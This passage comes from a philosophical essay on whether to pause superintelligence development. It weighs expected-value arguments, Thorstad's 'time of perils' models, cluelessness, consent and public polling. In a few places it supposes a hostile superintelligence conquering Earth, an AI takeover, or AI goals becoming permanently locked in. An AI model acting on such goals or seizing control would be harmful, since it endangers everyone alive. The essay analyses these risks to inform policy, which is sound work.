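Settlements might not be able to multiply this way forever, or a single disaster might be able to strike them all at once. Wilkinson replies that the model needs only a nonzero probability of being right, because mixing it with any forecast that has a defined expected value still leaves the expected value of the mixture undefined. Plain expected value theory would then rank no option above any other, not even saving a child above doing nothing, and it would not even rank two identical options as equally good.

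His repair starts by lining up an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. He cuts off an equal share of the probability at each end, calculates the expected value of what remains, and sees what number the result approaches as the cuts shrink to nothing. In symbols, the value of option O is

lim(ε→0) ∫ v(P) dP, taken from P = ε to P = 1 − ε,

where v(P) is the value of the outcome a fraction P of the way up the line. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme, they cancel and the result is zero. To compare lopsided futures, Wilkinson applies the same cuts to the difference between two options. Saving a child is then better than doing nothing. Lowering the risk of extinction is an improvement if the future is more likely to be good than bad, and makes things worse if it is more likely to be bad.

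The repair has two drawbacks. It violates a standard principle of expected value theory, that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of them is better. And in Wilkinson's model, if the prospects for the future favour good outcomes, the slightest increase in the chance of reaching that future outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now, so someone who adopted the repair to save expected value theory would become even more fanatical. Certain kinds of risk sensitivity would also make the calculation work, by giving extreme outcomes less weight, but Wilkinson wants to show that risk-neutral people have another option.

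### Whose probability is tiny?

For society as a whole, the case for caution about superintelligence doesn't depend on any of these tiny probabilities. If a pause lowered the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent, it would save 80 million expected lives among people alive today, before subtracting any losses the pause causes. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a thousand would get the same result.

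Tiny probabilities can still affect the argument through estimates of how many people are yet to live. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people is an average over many possible futures. If such an average came mostly from a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁰ people, anyone who ignores chances that small would have to use a much lower estimate.

For a single donor, the argument does depend on a tiny probability of enormous stakes under Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions. On those assumptions, $100 spent on making superintelligence safer lowers the risk by one part in a trillion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, that saves 0.008 expected lives, less than the 0.025 saved by the same $100 spent on mosquito nets. The donation beats the nets only if future people count. If the risk were 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and money could remove the same share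 of it, the donation would save 0.8 expected lives among people alive today. The argument would then no longer need to count future people, but the donor's chance of making the difference would still be only one in 10 billion.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this objection after a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin's comparison with politics. A volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, and Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning only because the chance is so small. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes the same comparison with voting.

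One commenter replied that Matthews's point was different: nobody has evidence that a donation's chance of preventing extinction is one in 10¹⁵ rather than some far smaller number, and the case for donating depends on which it is. Elections do differ in this respect. Officials count every vote, and past results show how often races are close, but researchers have no similar record of catastrophes prevented by safety work. The comparison with voting shows that a small chance of making a difference is no reason to do nothing, but it doesn't show how small a donation's chance is.

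When people have a reasonable estimate of what a group can achieve, ignoring each member's share can lead the group to a bad decision. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each lowers it by one in a million. Under a rule that ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, each would conclude that the work is pointless. If they all quit for that reason, expected deaths would rise by 80 million.

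A defender of the rule could ask what the whole group should do instead of what each member should do. This also distinguishes the researchers from the mugger's victims, because small probabilities deserve more attention when they add up to a substantial one. The researchers' contributions add up to one percentage point. But if there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magical powers, and a billion people give him their wallets, the chance that any of them benefits is still one in 10 quadrillion.

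The same test applies to harm. If a laboratory skips a safety test and so adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, it causes 8 million expected deaths, and one in a thousand is not tiny. Häggström's warning against judging each new model separately also applies here. A laboratory that ignored a one-in-a-million risk at every release would run a total risk of about one in a thousand over a thousand releases.

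### Doubting claims of vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reply to the mugger soon after Yudkowsky described the problem. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others. So before looking at any evidence, we should assign a lower probability to a particular person having that much influence when the number is larger. If the probability falls in proportion to the number, promising to help a thousand times as many people makes the promise a thousand times less believable, so the expected benefit stays the same and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

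Yudkowsky objected that this would make people reject a claim of vast influence even when the evidence was overwhelming. Whether it would depends on how they treat the evidence. Evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false only doubles the claim's odds, but far stronger evidence can overcome a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet a careful look is enough to establish it, because an observer would be very unlikely to see that order if the cards were in a different one. The mugger's words barely change the odds, since a liar would say the same thing.

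Whether a donor should fund a long shot depends on how sceptical they are to begin with. Suppose a charity claims to save 100 lives for every $100, and that such charities either do this or achieve nothing. Expert reviewers approve 90 percent of those that work and 1 percent of those that don't, so approval multiplies the odds that a charity works by 90. If one such charity in a million works, a donor should expect $100 given to an approved one to save about 0.009 lives, and should buy mosquito nets instead. If one in 10,000 works, the figure is about 0.9 lives and the charity is the better choice. Nobody knows which starting probability is right for AI safety work, and evidence that AI is dangerous would not by itself show that a particular project makes it safer.

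A sceptic could also doubt the size of the future. If it is suspicious that people alive today could decide the fate of 10¹⁶ others, one explanation is that there will never be that many. But even if only the 8 billion people now alive count, a launch with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone still means 800 million expected deaths. Evidence that a government or a leading laboratory can affect such a launch is much easier to find than evidence that a $100 donation can. Leaving out future people does remove the main reason for treating a delay as a small loss, because deaths from disease and old age then count for much more in the decision.

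## Is the long-run payoff from lowering the risk as large as claimed?

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity will last for another billion years. Many people fear extinction this century because humans keep developing new technologies that could destroy them. If they are right, later centuries could be at least as dangerous as this one. Humanity would then probably not last even a thousand years, and preventing one catastrophe would save far fewer future lives than Bostrom calculated.

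### High risk and a short future

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument. In his simplest model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century that humanity survives has the same value v and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

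v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they get v for this century and v × (1 − r) / r for the later ones, which adds up to v / r. The gain is therefore

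f × r × v / r = f × v.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. If people compare equal cuts in percentage points instead, the work is worth less when the risk is high. If v is the value of a century of human life, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 0.005v when it is 20 percent.

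These gains are still large by ordinary standards. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, v is 8 billion lives, and removing a hundredth of a 20 percent risk saves 80 million lives. The same reduction saves 16 million if we count only people alive today. Including future generations therefore makes the gain five times larger, compared with more than a million times larger in Bostrom's calculation.

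That difference greatly affects the decision rule. The limit of one in 100 million for a ten-year delay is based on a billion years being at stake. If humanity can expect only about 500 more years whatever happens, the limit is 10 / 500, or 2 percent, the same as Aaronson's.

Thorstad tries to recover the larger payoff by supposing that later centuries might be better than this one, with more people living happier lives. A 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk then gains 0.5v if value grows linearly, 4.5v if it grows with the square of the number of centuries, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity settled space in every direction at a constant speed. With cubic growth and a risk of only 0.02 percent per century, the gain is about 75 billion v, so assuming faster growth makes a high risk even more damaging to the case for a large payoff. Exponential growth could make the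 expected value infinite, but Thorstad doubts that such growth can last, because at 2.1 percent a year average income would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

People today might also lower the risk in every later century, but this helps less than one might expect. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century gains only five ninths of v, while cutting it by nine tenths gains 45v.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

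Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looks for similar errors in published calculations. One is confusing the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in one period. Bostrom's one-in-100-million reduction saves 100 million expected lives only if it raises the chance that humanity lasts the full billion years. To have one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. Someone who puts this century's risk at 10 percent has to explain how the risk could fall that far.

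Another mistake is to ignore the dangers that remain after people prevent a particular catastrophe. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in which extinction by disease would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life, equivalent to a population of 10 billion surviving for a million years. If other dangers carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, humanity would survive for about 100 centuries on average after escaping the disease, instead of 10,000, and the loss would be about 100 times smaller.

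The third is to neglect how populations grow. A model by Christian Tarsney assumes that settlers reach a planet and move on to the next at once, but demographers think they would more likely stay until it became crowded. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's argument, if each planet takes 1,000 years to settle, Tarsney's model favours work on existential risk only when the risk of extinction stays below about 0.145 percent per century. Without that delay, the limit is almost ten times higher.

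### A time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best reply to his argument is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. Survivors of this century can then expect about 10,000 more. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting them by 0.2 × f, so the gain is

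0.2 × f × 10,000 × v = 2,000 × f × v.

This gain is 2,000 times the gain in the simplest model, but it shrinks quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 percent in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
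|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

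Thorstad then asks why the danger should fall so far and so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how. Thorstad grants that a more united world would take extinction more seriously, because each government now looks after only its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so unity could make the problem at most about 20 times as important to them. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth could presumably reach Mars too.

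Economic growth offers a better argument. Because extra consumption matters less to richer people, as in Jones's growth model, they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), the risk at any time is proportional to

(consumption)^ε / (safety output)^β,

where ε and β measure how strongly each affects the danger. If both are 1, for example, and consumption doubles while safety output grows eightfold, the risk falls to a quarter. Aschenbrenner finds that under a range of assumptions, a society that spends optimally will drive the risk towards zero fast enough to have a real chance of lasting billions of years. Under other assumptions, growth adds danger faster than any spending can remove it, and catastrophe is certain eventually.

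Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to AI. The danger from AI grows with technology more than with consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Governments may spend too little on safety, because each would rather let the others pay. Even in Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for several centuries before it falls, which would greatly reduce the gain from surviving this century.

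Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that faster progress can reduce the total risk by shortening the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, spending a century there gives about an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, and passing through in 50 years gives about 10 percent. The 2025 version concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good reason not to halt all technology. It is less relevant to a pause limited to superintelligence, because the 2024 result concerns accelerating every kind of technology together. During such a pause, researchers could keep working on vaccines and AI safety.

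### Would superintelligence end the danger?

*High risk, low reward* leaves out the most important argument here, that superintelligence could itself end the time of perils. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. A superintelligence with good goals might spot an engineered disease before it spread, or prevent a nuclear war. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains how such protection could last. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload old versions to check that their goals have not changed, so institutions they enforced could be far more stable than human ones.

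This protection would have to work for about a million years to produce a gain of 2,000 × f × v. New inventions might create dangers that even a superintelligence could not contain, or several superintelligences might fight each other. Whatever kept a good government in place could also keep a tyranny in place. Still, people who think a superintelligence could defeat all of humanity can't easily deny that it could stop a small group of humans from releasing a virus.

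If a successful launch of superintelligence would end the other dangers to humanity, making the launch safer is enormously valuable, but waiting is dangerous too. Suppose those other dangers carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe per century. Waiting ten years then exposes humanity to about a 2 percent risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe from the launch by at least 2 percentage points. A fall from 10 to 5 percent would be more than enough. If superintelligence would leave the other dangers unchanged, humanity's future is short either way, and the highest acceptable risk from the launch is close to 2 percent. The median estimate in AI Impacts' fourth survey was 10 percent, so on that estimate waiting is right in both cases, provided it makes the launch safer.

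### Is a small chance of a long future enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Thorstad in *Rule high stakes in, not out*. Thorstad had argued that the time of perils hypothesis was not well supported. Chappell points out that it does not have to be probable. Someone who gives it a 1 percent chance, and gives the simplest model the other 99 percent, should expect a gain of

0.01 × 2,000 × f × v + 0.99 × f × v ≈ 21 × f × v.

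The unlikely hypothesis accounts for about 95 percent of the total. A critic could show that the stakes are low only by establishing that every credible route to a long future is extremely improbable, or that some equally credible possibility cancels it out.

Thorstad answered in December 2025 that a small probability needs an argument just as a large one does, since anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils hypothesis also requires that the risk be high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and stay low for a million years or more. If each of these four claims had a 10 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be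 one in 10,000, and the expected gain would be only about 1.2 × f × v.

Chappell's arithmetic is correct, but Thorstad is right that we can't use it to work out how probable the hypothesis is. In this example, the hypothesis at least doubles the expected gain if its probability is above about one in 2,000. It seems much more credible than eternal carols, because people want to survive and will keep trying to reduce the danger, and superintelligence offers at least one way to do so. These are reasons to put the probability above one in 2,000, though they don't establish a particular figure.

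A commenter on Chappell's post objected that expecting a long future requires absurd confidence about the risk in distant centuries. For example, if the risk is one in 1,000 in the fiftieth century and halves every century after that, it is below one in 10¹⁷ by the hundredth. The commenter later withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk could fall much more slowly, to 1/N in the Nth century, and the expected length of the future would still be infinite.

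That concession was too generous. If the risk is 1/N from the second century onwards, the chance of surviving N centuries is also 1/N. Over a billion years, the expected number of centuries is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000,000 ≈ 17.

The sum would be infinite only if the universe stayed habitable forever. If the risk were half as high in every century, the expected number would be about 7,000. So a modest difference in how fast the danger fades can change the value of the future by a factor of several hundred, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell the two cases apart.

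### Would a long future be good?

All these calculations assume that the future would be worth having. It might instead contain suffering on an enormous scale, a possibility known as a risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk. For example, huge numbers of digital minds might live in misery, or factory farming might spread to other planets. Such a future could be longer and far more populous than human history so far, so preserving it would do great harm.

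*Axiological Cluelessness* argues that people may know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. In the forecaster Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of history depends on future knowledge, which nobody can predict without already having it. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme, the expected value of the distant future is zero. Preventing extinction then matters mainly because it saves people alive now. Counting only those people reduces the loss from extinction in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation from 10¹⁶ years of life to 4 × 10¹¹. Most of their estimates of the cost of saving a year of life are then higher than those for top global health charities.

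This conclusion is fragile. Let q be the chance that the future is good, and suppose that a good future is worth N and a bad one −N. The expected value is

(2q − 1) × N.

If N is 10¹⁶ years of life and q is 50.1 percent, this gives 20 trillion years, about 50 times the 4 × 10¹¹ years that people alive now stand to lose. The preprint finds in a similar model that 50.1 percent is enough for most estimates to beat the charities. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure that q is between 49.9 and 50.1 percent. Many people try to make the world better and hardly anyone tries to make it as bad as possible, which is some reason to put q higher. But good intentions have not prevented factory farming, and people might treat digital minds no better than farmed animals.

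Suffering-focused views, which give the prevention of suffering priority over the creation of happiness, set a much higher bar. If a bad future counts for k times as much as a good one, the future has positive expected value only if

q > k / (1 + k).

This limit is 50 percent when k is 1, about 91 percent when k is 10 and about 99 percent when k is 100. Pettigrew's risk-averse donor reaches a similar result by giving extra weight to bad outcomes instead of to suffering. Anyone who limits how good the world can be but not how bad, a view Parfit rejected, does too. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is close to the best possible outcome, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the chance that all those systems fill with suffering were more than about one in 10²².

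None of these views makes a reckless launch attractive, because, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argued, it could lead to a miserable world. An AI that is indifferent to the minds it creates, or a dictator who controls an obedient AI, might cause this. A pause could also help a dictator if it concentrated power in a single government.

### A civilisation without humans

On the total view, happy digital minds would offset part of the loss if a superintelligence killed everyone. But if the machines had no experiences, their civilisation would have no value on most accounts of wellbeing.

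Suppose the AI civilisation would be worth a fraction a as much as a human-led future. The long-run part of the loss L is then multiplied by 1 − a. If a is one half, the limit on acceptable risk in the example with a billion years at stake rises from one in 100 million to one in 50 million, which hardly matters. To raise the limit to 1 percent, a would have to be 99.9999 percent. If a is negative because the machines suffer, L is larger than it would be if the universe were empty.

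A more radical view holds that only the survival of some civilisation affects the distant future, because everything else fades with time. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that on this view, preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a long-run priority, since civilisation would survive even if humans did not. The paper itself holds that differences between civilisations would last. The goals of the first powerful AI systems could become permanent, and those goals might not include anyone's happiness. Even if the AI civilisation were nearly as valuable as a human one, that would not help the 8 billion people who died.

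### When nobody can foresee the consequences

Even someone sure that a long future would be good may not know which choices lead to it. In an example by the philosopher James Lenman, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who becomes a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act could have effects like this, because it can change who is born. Philosophers call the inability to foresee such effects cluelessness. This is a direct problem for consequentialism, because the unknown effects could be far larger than the ones people consider when they choose.

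In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about an act's long-run effects. In the first, the possibilities cancel. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving them on the kerb, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The immediate benefit of helping therefore decides the matter. In the second, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, affects population, economic growth and politics, and each of these could help or harm later generations.

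Some philosophers think it is a mistake to assign a single probability in such cases. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* describes Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There is no obvious basis for any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so a range such as 10 to 80 percent may seem more reasonable. Mogensen has argued that with ranges like this, people who care about all the consequences may be unable to say even that a highly effective charity does more good than an ordinary one.

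Whether to support a pause in developing superintelligence is a clear case of complex cluelessness. A pause would give safety researchers more time, but it could also move the work to less careful developers, leave people exposed to other dangers for longer or strengthen governments that abuse their power. Suppose the evidence leaves open whether a pause would raise the chance of a good long-run future by 5 percentage points or lower it by 2. An official who settles on a best estimate of plus 1.5 points should support the pause, but one who refuses to narrow the range cannot rank it above or below a launch. Even if the pause were certain to save a million lives, that official still could not rank the two, because with 10¹⁶ lives to come, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the chance of a good future is worth a trillion lives.

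Chappell thinks this kind of doubt would also undermine reasonable expectations. People can reasonably expect that the inventor of the paperclip increased the number of paperclips that will ever exist, even though history is unpredictable. In the same way, they can expect that trying to prevent a catastrophe makes it less likely. He adds in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that someone who is unsure whether they are clueless should act on the possibility that they are not, since only that possibility gives them a reason to choose one action over another.

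A commenter answered that this works only if being clueless means expecting an effect of exactly zero. Suppose the official puts half their confidence in the range from −2 to +5 and half in the view that a pause gains 1 point. The average then runs from −0.5 to +3, which includes both losses and gains, so the official still can't tell from it whether to pause.

Cluelessness about long-run effects is not by default a reason to launch or to pause, because the effects of launching are at least as hard to foresee. It is also less serious for extinction than for most other outcomes. The effects of a charity or an election may fade or reverse, but extinction lasts, so anyone with good evidence that a pause would prevent it already knows one of the pause's main long-run effects. That evidence would have to show that safety research makes progress during a pause and that rivals do not take over the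 work. If it raised the official's lowest estimate of the pause's net benefit above zero, the pause would be better on every estimate. Without such evidence, the official might decide on the foreseeable effects, which mostly fall on people alive now.

### Surviving well

*Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, argues that Bostrom's maxipok rule neglects ways of improving the future that can matter as much as avoiding an existential catastrophe. In its main example, terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and governments can remove the 1 percent risk by forming a strong world government. But that government would be somewhat authoritarian and would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, then

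- without the world government, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99;
- with it, the expected value is 1 × 95 = 95.

Maxipok recommends the world government, although it is the worse choice.

The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the ideal, but Forethought's paper gives reasons to doubt this. A dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid moral arguments to keep the same goals. Different groups could also divide up space and use their shares differently, which would leave the total value anywhere between very bad and excellent.

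If the futures in which humanity survives would fall far short of what is possible, improving them could be worth more than preventing extinction. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent and that surviving futures would achieve, on average, 20 percent of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is then 18 percent of the best possible. Removing the risk entirely would raise it to 20 percent. Raising the average surviving future to 30 percent, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 27 percent.

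This gives people another reason to delay superintelligence, because its arrival could lock in who holds power and what rights digital minds have. Forethought's paper lists postponing such decisions as one way to improve them, and suggests using the time for wider moral debate. The same point also limits what people should accept for safety. A pause that lowered the risk from 10 to 5 percent but required permanent surveillance would be worthwhile only if the surveillance made surviving futures less than about 5.3 percent worse.

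Nobody knows how to improve the distant future reliably, which weakens this approach. Greaves and Tarsney, whom Chappell quotes in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, note that extinction has a clear mechanism that makes its effects permanent, while most other attempts to shape the far future rely on much more speculative chains of causes. For example, a law on digital minds might last a million years or be repealed by the next parliament. Given this uncertainty, keeping decisions open is easier to defend than fixing a particular set of values, because later generations could correct mistakes.

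## May a few people expose everyone to the risk?

Expected value depends on what might happen and how likely it is, but not on who makes the choice. If anyone launches a superintelligence, a few people at one company will probably make the decision, and nearly everyone who could die from it will have had no say. Some critics think this makes a launch wrong even if its expected value is high.

In Häggström's example, the taxi driver who wants to jump the rising drawbridge asks his passengers first. If he accelerated without asking, they would still stand to save five minutes and face a 1 percent chance of death, so the expected value would be the same. But he would wrong them in a further way, by gambling with their lives without their permission. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the other eight billion people on Earth whether he may risk their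 lives.

### Whose limit on risk?

Häggström applies the Faust parameter to AI development in general, but Aaronson, who invented it, defined it more narrowly. In *Should GPT exist?*, he described it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2 percent. A scientist who has spent his life on such questions may find that risk acceptable, but a farmer who has never wondered about quantum gravity would gain much less from the answers and lose just as much in a catastrophe.

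Some readers mistook the 2 percent for a forecast. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and on balance he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's limit to each release separately, and that warning would hold even if everyone shared the limit. If seven companies each released five models at a 2 percent risk per release, none of them would have broken the limit, but humanity would have only a 49 percent chance of surviving all 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, the risk from each release would have to be less than 0.06 percent. Somebody would also have to divide the 2 percent among the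 companies, and none of them has the authority to do that.

### Can eight billion people consent?

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without informed consent, however much good the operation would do. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked in *Informed Consent out of Context* (2006) whether the same requirement could govern technologies that endanger the public. A patient who refuses surgery stops only their own operation, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction alone, so each refusal would have to stop the project for everyone. If only one person in a million refused a launch, 8,000 people would veto it. This rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people rich. But in Hansson's view, anything weaker is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström).

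A universal veto also fails when people want opposite things. Someone dying of cancer could refuse to consent to a delay, and launching and delaying cannot both require everyone's agreement. Anyone who treats delay as the default has to explain why deaths from AI would need consent when deaths from disease do not. The usual explanation is that developers would cause the deaths from AI but only fail to prevent those from disease. Most consequentialists deny that this difference matters morally.

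Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself, because people do it whenever they drive to work or talk to someone while they have the flu. Decker thinks that replying that superintelligence is much more dangerous than driving concedes the case to consequentialism, because that reply depends on the size of the risk. Aaronson makes the related point that one could ask who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, cars and radio, just as critics ask who gave AI companies the right to release their models.

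Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others, and allows exceptions when the risk belongs to a fair social practice that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, and nearly everyone gains from roads. Very few people will control a superintelligence, so they would endanger everyone else while facing almost no such danger from them. The people exposed would need a secure share of the benefits in return, which nobody has promised them. Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, adds that rich countries have created most of today's risk of extinction, while people elsewhere face it too and may want nothing to do with it.

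Decker also believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality if offered it. But these people can be asked, so no one should guess their answer, just as a surgeon should ask a patient who is awake.

### Public support as a substitute

Häggström agrees that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his 2025 paper, he writes that within a democracy this would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

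The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it (full text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Its early supporters included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It later had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

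The scientific condition concerns the size of the risk, and the public condition concerns who may accept it. Suppose nearly all scientists agreed that a launch carried a risk of only 0.5 percent, but most people still opposed it. Aaronson's limit would allow the launch, but the Statement would not. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That describes the scientific condition well but leaves out the public one, because people could refuse a system that had passed every safety test. The Statement also doesn't specify how much agreement makes a consensus, or which countries' publics have to approve.

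The institute released the Statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Sixty-four percent then said it should never be developed, or only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Thirty percent chose "never". Only 16 percent wanted development to proceed through normal business or as fast as possible. Decker is right that many people want what superintelligence might offer, since 58 percent thought an end to disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it. But most still opposed building it before it was shown to be safe. People who work in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52 percent.

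Voters' support for a ban on advanced AI depends heavily on the alternatives offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 82 percent of whom agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. When the choice was between banning more powerful systems until research proves them safe and having no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent preferred the standards. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68 percent supported a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Pollsters asked those voters whether they would support or oppose the bill, so the result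 doesn't show how many would have preferred standards.

Support for a pause is weaker when pollsters mention what people would give up. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a survey conducted that month in six Western countries. In it, 45 to 51 percent said AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 to 40 percent wanted to continue for the sake of significant benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

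These polls are good evidence that developers lack strong public support for building superintelligence under present conditions. They are weaker evidence about what people would accept later, because none of the questions gave a probability of catastrophe to weigh against the benefits. The polls also leave out Asia, Africa and Latin America, where most people live. A majority cannot consent for the minority. If 60 percent of the world's people accepted the risk, the other 3.2 billion would still face it against their will.

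### What each person could object to

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each objection to a principle must come from one person's point of view, so people cannot pool their objections. In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, and he is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

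Adding up gains and losses can give a very different answer. A product that saved each of 8 billion people five minutes would save about 76,000 years in total, as much time as 1,900 people would lose if they died with 40 years left to live. Someone who counted only time would accept up to 1,900 such deaths for the product. A contractualist would refuse, because no one person's gain of five minutes can justify another person's death.

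A launch with a 10 percent risk gives each person a strong objection of their own. A 20-year-old with 60 years to live would lose six years of life expectancy. If other people stand to gain only profit, fame or cheaper goods, her objection outweighs any of theirs. It would be just as strong if she were the only person in danger, so the argument doesn't depend on the figure of 800 million expected deaths.

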